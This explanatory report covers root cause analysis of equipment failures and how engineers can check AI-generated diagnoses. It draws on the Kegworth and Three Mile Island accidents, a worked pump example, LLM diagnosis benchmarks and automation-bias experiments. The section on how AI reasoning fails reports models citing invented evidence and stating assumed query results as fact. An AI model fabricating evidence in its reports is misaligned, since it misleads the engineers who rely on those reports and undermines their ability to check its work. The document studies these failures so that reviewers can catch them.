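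The commander at Kegworth later said he suspected the right engine because he thought smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and that cabin air came mostly from that engine. This reasoning might have worked fairly well for other aircraft he had flown, but in the 737-400 some of the cabin air comes from the left engine. He also had no confirmation yet of smoke in the cabin, and the pilots had smelled the fumes in the cockpit. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had much influence in the few seconds available. It still shows the risk of assuming that a mechanism from similar equipment applies, a mistake that an LLM trained on text about thousands of pumps could easily make.

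The size of the reading also mattered at Three Mile Island. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The operators discounted this because a slight leak had long kept the pipe near that temperature, and the valve had just opened briefly, which would have left some heat behind. Both could explain a hot pipe, but recorded temperatures reached 285°F, well above what the leak had produced, and the leftover heat should have faded. An engineer who accepts an innocent explanation for a warning sign should work out what reading that explanation would produce, then check the reading again ten minutes later.

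### Rival causes and the evidence that separates them

Evidence can fit a diagnosis perfectly and still be no reason to prefer it over another. In 2012 the crew of another Boeing 737 felt sudden vibration during the climb, and someone reported a burning smell in the cabin. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Boeing 737-33V, G-THOO, 11 February 2012* (2014), the source was a failed bearing assembly in an air-conditioning unit, and neither engine was at fault. The Kegworth investigators considered the same possibility, but found nothing in that aircraft's air-conditioning machinery that had failed before the impact.

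The engineer can work out how much each sign should count. She starts with the prior probability of each cause, which is its probability before she looks at the evidence from this trip. Suppose 60% of past trips of such pumps were traced to bearings, 30% to strainers and 10% to relays. These shares are only as accurate as the investigations behind them. If her colleagues have spent years approving bearing diagnoses without reading them, 60% is too high.

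For each sign she then estimates a likelihood, which is the chance of seeing that sign if a given cause were the true one. The new probability of each cause is

(prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the causes)

For vibration, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the bearing, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the strainer and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the relay. She divides each by their sum, 0.79, to get the third row of the table. She then repeats the step with the inlet pressure, using the third row as her new priors.

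| | Bearing | Strainer | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of high vibration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the vibration | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood that inlet pressure falls first | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the inlet pressure | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.002 |

The vibration that the AI cited was real and raised the probability of a bearing fault, but nearly all of that increase came from a drop in the probability of a relay fault. The vibration barely helps distinguish a bad bearing from a blocked strainer, because a blocked strainer makes the pump vibrate almost as often as a bad bearing does. The inlet pressure is 18 times as likely to fall first with a blocked strainer as with a bad bearing, so that reading moves the strainer ahead. Together, the two signs are 16 times as likely with a blocked strainer as with a bad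 bearing. The bearing would remain the more likely cause only if it had been more than 16 times as likely as the strainer before either sign was considered.

This arithmetic assumes that the two signs are independent for a given cause, so that among pumps with blocked strainers, those whose pressure fell first vibrate no more often than the rest. That is false here, because low pressure makes a starved pump vibrate. The error makes little difference, because if the individual likelihoods are right, the strainer's probability is at least 0.86 however closely the two signs are linked.

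Counting one piece of evidence twice would matter much more. Suppose the main log also contained a low-pressure alarm triggered by the same inlet gauge. If she treated the alarm as independent evidence, the strainer's probability would rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although she had learned nothing new. A long AI report can easily repeat evidence in this way, for example by listing a reading, an alarm and an operator's note that are all based on one sensor.

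The result also depends on the 0.05. If the gauge had a history of false dips and showed one in 30% of bearing failures instead of 5%, the strainer's probability would be only about 0.57. These numbers are guesses, and few engineers will do this calculation in the middle of the night. But an engineer can ask, without any arithmetic, whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the cause were something else.

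At Three Mile Island, the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. In fact, the system was losing water through a valve that had stuck open, and the level was rising because steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank. The rising level was consistent with both explanations, but the operators could have used the pressure to tell them apart. It was falling, as it should during a leak, whereas pumping in too much water should have raised it.

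When existing records can't distinguish between the possible causes, someone has to run a test. The quickest useful test should often come before the test for the most probable cause. Suppose opening the strainer takes one hour and opening the bearing takes twelve. Based on the vibration alone, the bearing is more than twice as likely as the strainer to be the cause. Even so, finding the fault or ruling out both takes about 9 hours on average if the crew opens the strainer first, compared with about 12 if it starts with the bearing. If the crew also has the pressure record, the averages are about 2.4 and 12.9 hours.

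### What stayed normal

A diagnosis implies which readings should have stayed normal as well as which should have changed, but failure reports tend to focus on what went wrong. In the pump case, the probabilities of the engineer's three causes add up to 1 only because she left out every other cause. A low level in the supply tank would also have lowered the inlet pressure first. But another pump draws from the same tank through its own strainer, and it ran all night at its normal inlet pressure, so the tank was not low. She can't rule out a partly closed valve in the failed pump's own inlet pipe, so she adds it to what the crew will check when they open the strainer.

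This question would have been very useful at Kegworth. The flight recorder showed no change in the right engine's readings while the left engine was surging. If the right engine had lost a blade, its readings should have changed. Trimble concluded that the pilots would have seen this if they had studied the instruments for longer. Once they had closed the right throttle, they could no longer make this comparison, because an idling engine and one at climb power should read differently anyway.

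An AI diagnosis especially needs this check if the system retrieved only records containing alarms, because its input may have left out the instruments that raised no alarm.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

A causal claim can have three strengths, and the evidence for a weaker one doesn't establish a stronger one.

Two things are associated when they tend to occur together. Vibrating pumps often have bad bearings, so vibration is a reason to inspect the bearing. But a new bearing won't necessarily stop the vibration.

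An intervention claim is about what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. If the crew cleans the strainer without replacing the bearing at the same time, and the inlet pressure then stays up and the pump runs smoothly, they have good evidence that the blockage was causing the vibration.

A counterfactual claim is about a particular failure, for example, that this pump would not have tripped at 02:14 if its strainer had been clean. RCA depends on such claims, but engineers can't rerun the failure to test them, so they have to argue from the mechanism, the timeline and the results of any interventions.

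Kegworth shows how an intervention can mislead. The pilots made two changes almost together: they disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and then closed the right throttle. When they disconnected the autothrottle, it happened to have just set the left engine to slightly lower power, and this most probably let that engine recover from its surging. The shuddering stopped within a second or two of the pilots closing the right throttle, and the smell of burning cleared after they shut the right engine down. Their action on the right engine therefore seemed to have cured the problem, and Trimble wrote that it would have taken "an exceptional crew" to question the connection. Severe vibration in the left engine continued, but the pilots no longer perceived it.

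Trimble considered that throttling back the right engine would have been entirely appropriate as the first step of a test in which the commander reduced power on each engine in turn. But this first step seemed to cure the shuddering, so the commander did not go on to test the left engine. Reversing a change also helps rule out coincidence. If the right engine had been causing the shuddering, opening its throttle again should have brought the shuddering back.

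The investigation into why the blade broke in the same accident is a better example. The engine maker believed from its certification tests that the blades had no severe vibration, and investigators first concluded that this was an isolated failure starting from a small, sharp mark on one blade. Then fan blades broke on two more 737-400s. All three fractures crossed the same section of blade, at similar engine speeds and altitudes, on engines that had completed a similar number of flights. This association pointed to a vibration that this version of the engine produced regularly.

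Engineers then fitted strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, to the blades of an engine on a test aircraft. Running the engine at the accident engine's climb power above 10,000 feet consistently set off a vibration that nobody had detected before. This was an intervention because the engineers chose the power setting. None of the stresses they measured exceeded what the blades could endure, so the conclusion that the vibration broke a blade depends on the expectation that blades vary and that some would experience higher stress than those tested.

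Trimble concluded that a flight test of this kind before the engine entered service would have exposed the vibration, and that the authorities could not have certified the engine until the maker had eliminated it. This explains much more than "a blade broke", and it gives regulators something to change.

An analysis that stops at a true counterfactual may still miss the deeper causes. Other investigations of Three Mile Island had named operator error as the fundamental cause, since the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed with the counterfactual but thought it did "not speak to the fundamental causes", so it examined what had confused the operators. Their training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system, and a light had led them to believe that the valve was shut. In the pump case, it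 is also true that the pump would have kept running with a clean strainer, but this doesn't explain why the strainer was dirty.

The counterfactual question can also lead an engineer to rule out a real cause. If the relay had been about to fail at 02:15, cleaning the strainer would have kept the pump running for only one more minute, but the clogged strainer would still have caused the trip at 02:14. The engineer should ask what caused the trip at 02:14 and record the relay as a second fault to fix.

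### When the test is unsafe or the evidence is gone

The most direct test of the strainer theory would be to restart the pump with the strainer still blocked and see whether it shakes, but that could wreck the pump. The engineer can instead look inside the strainer, turn the shaft by hand, or compare the records with an earlier trip whose cause is known. If she needs a running test, she can put a spare pump on a test rig and gradually restrict its inlet.

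The Kegworth investigators relied heavily on evidence from other engines. They compared the left engine's behaviour with that of an engine run on the ground with part of one fan blade missing, and with the flight recording from one of the later blade failures. Both matched the vibration levels from the accident, which supported the conclusion that the left engine had initially lost part of just one blade. This explains why it could run almost normally for so long.

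But a substitute test is informative only if it reproduces the conditions that matter. Before certification, the maker had tested the engine at sea level, at fan speeds higher than it could reach in service, and found no dangerous vibration. Reaching those speeds on the ground required an adjustable nozzle, which changed the airflow through the fan. The instability was so faint that background noise hid it, although everyone had expected any instability to be detectable. Similarly, a pump running smoothly on a rig with clean, cold water is weak evidence of how it will behave with warm water and debris.

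Evidence can also be destroyed before anyone looks for it. When the fan broke up, the blades clashed and stripped away the original surface where the crack had started, so investigators could no longer see whether there had been a mark there. Judging by how little metal was missing, any mark must have been very small, but a relatively minor one would have been enough to start a crack at that point if the blade was vibrating as they suspected. Their case for the vibration didn't depend on the missing surface, because the other two fractures had started elsewhere on the blade without any detectable damage.

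The pump's evidence is just as easy to lose. A night crew may rinse out the strainer and throw away the debris before the engineer arrives. She can then ask the crew what they saw, look for photographs and check whether the inlet pressure is higher after the cleaning at the same flow. If the answers are vague, she should call the cause "probable" and name the missing evidence. It is better to photograph the strainer before anyone cleans it and to copy the data before the recorder overwrites it.

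### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

With a 0.89 probability that the strainer is the cause, the engineer is fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is wrong. Whether she needs to be certain depends on what she does next. Opening the strainer with the pump isolated takes an hour and does no harm if she is mistaken. But there is still about one chance in nine that the bearing is failing, and restarting the pump could then destroy it. So before a restart, she wants somebody to turn the shaft, and then to stand by with a vibration meter when the pump starts.

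The Kegworth crew faced a similar choice. Throttling back the right engine was easy to undo, but shutting it down left the aircraft dependent on the left engine, and when that failed the crew could not restart the right one in time. The checklist called for a shutdown for severe vibration only if abnormal engine readings accompanied it, and the pilots had seen none. Nothing on the recorder indicates that they looked at the instruments again before shutting the engine down, just over two minutes after the vibration began.

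The engineer's decision is to investigate further. Her record should let a colleague who wasn't there see what she checked, what she inferred and what would change her mind. It could be as short as this:

To separate one cause from another, an engineer asks what else could produce the same evidence and which checks would distinguish the possibilities. Suppose an AI report blames a pump trip on a failing bearing and cites high vibration. The vibration log confirms the figures (9 mm/s at the trip, against a limit of 8), but a blocked strainer would cause the same vibration. The engineer therefore checks the inlet pressure, which the AI did not have. After matching the two recorders' clocks at the trip, the engineer finds that the pressure began to fall six minutes before the vibration rose and reached 0.3 bar, below the 0.5 bar minimum. The pressure recovered when the pump stopped, so the engineer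 believes the gauge, and the other pump on the same tank ran normally, so the tank was not low. The engineer now considers a blocked strainer roughly 90% likely, though a partly closed inlet valve would look the same and a failing bearing remains possible. Before allowing a restart, the engineer isolates the pump, checks the valve, opens and photographs the strainer, and turns the shaft by hand. If the strainer were clean and the valve open, the next step would be to open the bearing. Instead, the valve is fully open, the shaft turns freely, and plastic sheeting covers about four-fifths of the strainer. The strainer is cleaned and nothing else is changed. When the pump restarts, the inlet pressure is 1.2 bar and a technician's handheld meter shows vibration of 3 mm/s. The engineer corrects the diagnosis to a blocked strainer but records it only as the proximate cause, because nobody yet knows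 where the sheeting came from or why the inlet pressure had not been connected to an alarm.

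## How AI diagnoses go wrong when they are tested

In the pump example, the AI cited a real vibration reading but identified the wrong part as the cause. Researchers study such mistakes by having AI systems diagnose failures with known causes. Most detailed tests of LLMs use web services because researchers can easily break one on purpose and record everything that follows.

### How a benchmark works

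A benchmark is a set of test cases scored in a fixed way. For example, the testers in *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study, put a defect into a payment service that made it reject every transaction. This triggered no alarms about the underlying machines, but error rates rose in the checkout, accounting and shipping services. An AI system searched the records, and the testers compared its answer with the correct one, the payment defect. They also ran the software without the defect, where the only correct answer was that there was no root cause.

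Testers who create a fault know where it is, but they still have to work out how it spread. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) used software to propose the steps from cause to symptom. Three reliability engineers then revised the steps independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team also repeated every fault several times before adding it to the benchmark.

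Other benchmarks, such as Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), draw on archives. *OpenRCA* contains 335 failures from three business systems, with over 68 gigabytes of records. Microsoft describes the failures as real-world, but Riddell and colleagues list those from one system, an online shop, as injected faults.

Scoring rules differ a lot between benchmarks, so a score of 40% on one and 40% on another can describe very different systems. An OpenRCA question can require the faulty component, the reason and the time the fault began, to within 60 seconds, and an answer gets the full score only if every requested item is right. On ITBench-AA, according to Hugging Face, an AI scores zero if it misses any root cause, and otherwise loses marks for naming components that were working properly.

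### How often the answer is right

When Microsoft released the OpenRCA benchmark in January 2025, the best system answered 11% of the cases correctly. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, which collects scores, lists 35% for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) report that the strongest published results they found came from RCAFlow, which scored between 34% and 47% on the benchmark's three parts. OpenRCA is also easier than diagnosing failures on the job, because it specifies which half hour every system should examine.

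Knowledge of the particular installation greatly improves AI diagnoses. RCAFlow's score fell to between 10% and 16% without its knowledge base. Gopal and Krishnan tested this more directly by giving GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence each time and changing only the written rules about which patterns point to which fault. It solved 11 of 78 cases with no rules, 15 with rules a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements, 19 with rules people developed with an AI assistant, and 28 with rules mined from past failures on a sister installation. In the pump case, a useful rule would be that inlet pressure falls before vibration rises when the strainer blocks. An engineer reviewing a diagnosis should check whether the AI had such rules for her plant or only general knowledge about pumps.

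Scores on newer benchmarks vary widely. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 LLMs on 500 cases, and the models named the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases on average. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) reports best scores of 78% on one system and 68% on another. Traversal, which built *ORCA-Bench* with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia, reports that the best models scored 25% and that models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal sells AI diagnosis, so it has an interest in how general-purpose models score.

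None of these scores come from the strongest models available in October 2026, so current error rates may be lower. The benchmarks also differ too much for an engineer to treat any one score as the error rate of her own system. But if a system were wrong even half the time, every report it produced would be worth testing in a way that could disprove it.

### How the reasoning fails

Riddell and colleagues tried to isolate the model's reasoning by removing most of its other work. Ordinary software turned the raw records into alerts, for example when a measurement strayed more than three standard deviations from its mean. The model received the alerts and had access to a map of the system showing which machine each program ran on and which programs called each other. It then proposed three causes, ranked by likelihood, each with a component, a type of fault and a route from the fault to an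 alert.

The researchers tested six open models with between 3 and 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They chose open models because companies can run them on their own computers, which may also matter to a plant that keeps its control network off the internet. Five of the models answered at once in some runs, alternated between reasoning and looking things up in others, and made a plan before carrying it out in the rest. The sixth could only answer at once. The 48,000 runs cover only 300 faults, some of which are time-shifted copies of rarer ones.

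| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the test | 152 | 148 |
| Components and machines on the map | 24 | 60 |
| Types of fault | 5 | 15 |
| Best result: first answer right | 31% | 3.5% |
| Best result: right answer among three | 36% | 8.8% |
| First answer right by random guessing | 2% | 0.1% |

An answer counts as right here only if both the component and the type of fault match the label.

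Letting models look things up did not reliably improve their diagnoses, and the smallest models did badly with it. Llama 3.2 included the right MicroSS component among its three answers in 31% of runs when it answered at once, but in only 5% when it had to plan. More data did not always help either. Removing the measurements made models worse at locating faults, and removing the logs made them worse at naming the type of fault, but removing the traces of calls between programs usually improved their overall results. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models focused too much on these calls and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. An engineer therefore can't assume that the AI took a decisive record into account just because it was in the input.

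These models are weak by current standards, and the kinds of mistake they made are more useful to a reviewer than their scores. Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs and defined 16 classes of reasoning failure, then had GPT-5 label them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled runs, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The average run contained about five failures.

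The examples in the table come from the instructions for GPT-5, except the one on weak evidence, which uses the pump. The last column gives a check for each failure.

| Failure | Example | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Citing a 12:05 disk alert that is not in the records | Find each cited record by component, measurement and time |
| Misread measurement | Taking a fall in memory use as a sign of high memory use | Work out what a rise or fall in that reading means |
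| Confusing observer and source | Blaming a service because it logged an error in another one | See whether the log entry points somewhere else |
| Wrong order | Blaming a data save at 12:20 for trouble that began at 12:15 | Put the times of cause and effect side by side |
| Unsupported link | Blaming a machine's disk for delays in a program that runs elsewhere | Trace the connection on the system drawing |
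| Too much precision | Blaming one copy of a login service when all copies show the same alerts | Ask what sets that unit apart from its twins |
| Arbitrary selection | Investigating one copy although another had the same alerts earlier | Ask why the search began there |
| Weak evidence | Citing vibration alone as proof of a bad bearing | Think of another cause that fits the same evidence |
| Failure to update | Still blaming a cache after a query showed it working normally | Compare the conclusion with the latest query results |
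| Assumed results | Assuming that a log shows a refused connection, then citing it as fact | Match each claimed result to a query that actually ran |
| Excessive speculation | Theorising about the system's layout without looking it up | Look for long reasoning with no queries |
| Going in circles | Opening reply after reply with the same plan | Look for planned checks that never happened |
| Fixing on one cause | Settling on high memory use despite alerts about other problems | Look for at least two rival causes that the AI explored |
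| Faulty logic | Concluding from one failed login that the whole service is down | Check whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence |
| Contradiction | Reporting no server errors, then several | Compare all statements about the same reading |
| Bad arithmetic | Reporting a 200% rise in errors when it was 20% | Recalculate the figures that the conclusion depends on |

Four of these were most clearly linked to wrong answers: fixating on one cause, going in circles, selecting arbitrarily and failing to update. Runs with any one of them were at least 45% less likely to be correct than runs without it. This is only an association, since a hard case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. A reviewer short of time could still start with these four, but would need the log of the AI's queries, because none of them may be visible in a polished final report.

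Riddell and colleagues consider the earliest alert a sensible place to start, but GPT-5.2 solved a net 8 more of 78 cases when Gopal and Krishnan removed an instruction to favour the earliest anomaly. They don't claim that the difference is statistically significant. The earliest abnormal reading can come from an unrelated disturbance or from the instrument with the most sensitive alarm. A reviewer checking for arbitrary selection should therefore ask why the AI started where it did, without insisting that the first alarm must be the cause.

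Newer models make similar mistakes. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs in *Beyond Fault Localization*, mostly with a Qwen model from February 2026 and some with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wrong diagnoses came from leaving out evidence, misreading it or reasoning without it. In one run, the AI reached the faulty service but never opened that service's measurements, then went back to the service where the symptom had appeared and blamed it instead. In the pump case, the equivalent would be finding the strainer on the drawing, not reading the inlet pressure, and returning to the vibration log. A reviewer can catch this by listing the components the AI visited and the readings it skipped.

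Lu and colleagues also built software that checks for these mistakes while the AI works. On two other benchmarks, it raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the system. This is good evidence that checking for these mistakes is worthwhile, but it does not show how well engineers would do it.

Designers can also try to stop an AI from settling on a cause too early. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for autonomous heavy vehicles in which several LLM analysts work in parallel from a neutral record of the incident, and one of them looks for alternative explanations. If the original fault ticket names a suspected cause, a separate analyst evaluates it. An engineer using a simpler system should check what the ticket said, because an AI that was given "pump tripped, probably bearing again" may just be repeating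 the operator's guess.

### Right answers with poor support

Most scores count a lucky guess as a success. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the LLMs correctly identified at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified route in only 61.5%, so about one in five of the correct identifications lacked a sound explanation. Lyu found that in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. Benchmark designers decide what counts as complete evidence, and an experienced engineer might sometimes settle for less, but the gap is too large for strict marking to explain all of it.

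A similar problem occurs when AI systems repair software. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, 0.5% to 23.2% of the repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process.

If an AI names the right cause by luck, the engineer still replaces the right part. The lucky guess can cause harm later if she relies on the AI's explanation to prevent the failure from recurring, or if a run of correct answers leads her to stop checking the evidence. She should record separately whether the AI named the right cause and whether the evidence supported it.

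Asking the AI to defend its diagnosis is a poor way to check it. Gopal and Krishnan gave an LLM the correct answers to failed cases and had it reconstruct the evidence for them. They warn that a model given the answer can build a chain of evidence that would not have identified that cause by itself. The same could happen if the engineer asks, "Why was it the bearing?" It would be more useful to ask for the best case for the strainer too, and compare both against the records.

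### Whether stated confidence means anything

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the diagnoses it calls 90% certain are correct. The scoring rules of OpenRCA and ITBench-AA leave out confidence, so "certainly the bearing" and "possibly the bearing" get the same score. Those scores give no basis for trusting a confidence percentage in a report.

The study by Riddell and colleagues offers an indirect test, because the models had to rank their three answers. If the ranking is informative, most of the correct answers should be in first place. When Qwen 3 (32B) answered at once on MicroSS, it ranked the correct answer first in 31% of runs and included it among the three in 36%, so about 86% of its correct answers came first. On Online Boutique the figures were 1.9% and 7.4%, so only about a quarter came first, compared with the third expected from random ordering.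 The ranking was therefore informative on MicroSS but apparently uninformative on Online Boutique, the harder system, where a reviewer would need it most.

Confident wording is no better a guide. In their instructions for GPT-5, Riddell and colleagues say that confident language about an alert nobody can find is a sign of invented evidence.

A company can check calibration on its own equipment by recording the confidence stated in each report and comparing it with what the repair revealed. If a system gave 90% confidence in 50 reports and only 30 were right, engineers should read its "90%" as roughly 60%. They need to check common and unusual faults separately, because a system could be well calibrated on common ones, such as bearing faults, but badly overconfident about the rest.

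### Tests on cars and machinery

Results on physical equipment look much better, but researchers also give the AI more help. In *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation*, Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026) used AI to diagnose faults in hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect a car's real electronic controllers to a simulation of the rest of the vehicle. The best model ranked the correct fault location first in 90% of cases for a petrol engine and 94% for an electric vehicle.

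The method begins with a healthy recording of the same drive. For each signal, it computes

deviation = |average in the faulty run − average in the healthy run| ÷ standard deviation in the healthy run

and finds the moment when the signal first became abnormal. It then looks up which signals belong to which possible fault location and how a fault at each location would spread. A search finds similar past cases. Only then does the LLM receive this evidence, choose between the locations on a fixed list and write an explanation.

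An engineer investigating a tripped pump has much less information than the method had. She has no recording of the same night with a healthy pump. The method also used a fixed fault period, 15 to 45 seconds into each recording, so it did not have to work out when the fault was active. Its library of past cases could include the same fault location at a different severity, although the researchers removed all data from the recording under test. The real cause was always among the options. The result is good evidence that an LLM can help locate familiar faults on a well-instrumented test bench, but it shows little about faults that nobody has seen before. A reviewer should ask what the AI used as "normal" and whether it could answer "none of these".

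Ouarrad and colleagues also cite earlier work on a simulated chemical plant, in which the variables with the largest deviations were often symptoms rather than causes. The pump's vibration was such a symptom.

### What experts correct in hazard analyses

Engineers in safety-critical industries also use LLMs to predict hazards. Siddique's review of earlier studies suggests that the results need a lot of correction. Siddique reports that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of an LLM's responses. Qi and colleagues tested four LLMs on HAZOP, a method in which engineers go through a plant's design asking what would happen if, say, a flow were too high or too low. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated made sense. Charalampidou and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 for STPA, a method that looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and experts had to correct about half of the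 actions it listed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied standard STPA to three hardware systems using LLMs from five vendors and found that thoroughness varied more than threefold between models.

These figures come from hazard prediction, so they don't measure how often an AI will misdiagnose a failure. RCA is a different task because it explains one event that has already happened and left records. A far-fetched answer can also do more harm in RCA, where it may lead a crew to repair the wrong machine, than in a hazard analysis, where it takes up some reading time.

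### What an injected fault leaves out

To get clean test cases from MicroSS, Riddell and colleagues started with 16,205 injected faults. They dropped 3,683 that overlapped with another fault or followed it too closely, then another 8,179 because the records had gaps of more than 30 minutes. This was reasonable for a study of reasoning, but engineers also have to diagnose plant failures with overlapping faults or missing records. Accuracy on such cases could be considerably lower, and a reviewer should be more suspicious of a diagnosis stated confidently when the records have gaps.

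Finding all the causes of a failure is also much harder than finding one of them. On OpenRCA 2.0, the LLMs found at least one correct service more than three times as often as they found the exact set of causes. Gopal and Krishnan's system was even given the number of causes in advance, which nobody at a plant would know. So when an engineer confirms the cause the AI named, she should also check whether it explains all the symptoms.

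The labels also stop at the immediate fault. If a tester fills a server's disk, "disk full" is the correct answer, and there is no missed maintenance behind it for the AI to find. Most RCA benchmarks therefore test whether an AI can find a proximate cause. A high score is no evidence that the AI can trace the underlying causes, such as how the sheeting got into the strainer.

Even for proximate causes, a good average score can mislead a buyer. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems and warned engineers not to assume that the overall winner is the best choice for their own system. A plant can run its own test by giving the AI records of old failures whose causes were confirmed by taking the equipment apart. The plant should include some records with missing data and remove the old investigation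 reports from anything the AI can search. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the AI gets 16 of 20 failures right, its true accuracy on similar failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

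## Laboratory experiments on whether operators catch a wrong diagnosis

A plant's engineers can estimate how often its AI is wrong by replaying old failures, but not how many of the wrong diagnoses they would reject. Measuring that requires showing people a diagnosis known to be false and recording what they do. Psychologists ran such experiments well before LLMs existed, mostly with students and simulated plants.

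### A simulated plant and its diagnostic aid

A laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several of the most informative experiments using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Every so often a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails, and a red alarm light comes on. The operator has to identify the fault and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, after which the light turns green if the choice was right. Otherwise the light stays red, and the operator has to keep the cabin within limits by hand while trying again.

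The diagnostic aid names a fault as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can check the diagnosis because each fault has its own pattern of tank levels, flow rates and recent trends. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, then stays visible for 10 seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings are needed to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four. The computer logs every click, so they can compare these with the readings the operator opened. For the hardest faults, readings alone cannot distinguish between two possible causes, so the operator also has to change something in the system and watch how it responds.

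At the same time, participants record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These extra tasks imitate the competing demands of a control room.

### How many people followed a false diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with AutoCAMS. In the first, the researchers trained 56 engineering students for several hours to find and manage every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. On the second day, the students worked in four groups of 14, one without help and the other three each with a different aid. The simplest aid only gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions itself once the participant had approved the diagnosis. The researchers told the three groups with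 aids that their aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and got the 19th wrong. Across the three aided groups, 18 of 42 people followed the false diagnosis, and the rate in each group was between 36% and 50%. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly. The groups were so small that the differences between the three aids mean little, and the pooled result is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 58%.

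The catch rate was therefore 57%. The aided groups made almost no mistakes on the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, so their false rejection rate must have been close to zero. In signal detection terms, these participants had a strong bias towards accepting the aid's diagnoses.

Even so, participants in this experiment did better with the aid than without it. The unaided group diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly over the same period. The aided participants got about 98% of the 19 faults right, if everyone who rejected the false diagnosis then found the real fault. At these rates, people would do better without the aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. Many of the LLMs in the benchmarks were wrong much more often than that, though reviewers would presumably become more suspicious of such a system.

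The most automated aid also made people quicker to agree with its diagnoses. Participants who had it took about 21 seconds to order a repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other aided groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. When a diagnosis could be confirmed only by changing something in the system, most of this group opened the right readings but tended to skip the change. In the pump example, this would mean reading the vibration log without turning the shaft. Manzey and colleagues think the habit carried over from the repair stage, where these participants never had to operate anything. However, this group followed the false diagnosis least often, at 36%.

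### Opening the right reading and missing what it shows

Click logs show that 11 of the 18 participants who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so a failure to check does not explain most of these cases. During the earlier faults, the aided groups had opened about 94% of the necessary readings on average, and the readings they stopped opening over time were mostly extra ones. The readings plainly contradicted the aid, and the participants had trained on exactly these faults.

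People who rejected the false diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the second group looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing alone can't establish this, because anyone who noticed a contradiction would look for longer. Some people might also have seen the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway.

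They designed the second experiment to tell these explanations apart. It had 88 new participants, again engineering students, and used only the most automated aid. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the critical false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how those readings related to each other. Only 11 people followed the false diagnosis. By comparing their answers with the click logs, the researchers found three forms of automation bias:

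- Six people had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not say correctly what the readings had shown.
- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid regardless. He could not give a clear reason.

Of the 77 participants who rejected the false diagnosis, only 4 could not recall every necessary reading they had checked.

Three of the four people in the middle group said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower. Manzey and colleagues liken this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. They also cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which airline pilots looked at the display showing what their autopilot system was doing and still got it wrong. The students may instead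 have seen a low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had just approved. A questionnaire given after the decision cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In either case, a record that an engineer opened the bearing log is weak evidence that she used it. It would be better to have her write down the value she found and the value that would have counted against the diagnosis. However, the experiment tested no remedy of this kind and found only four people with the problem.

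*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already presented the results from the same 88 students. The two papers describe one experiment, so the later one is not a replication.

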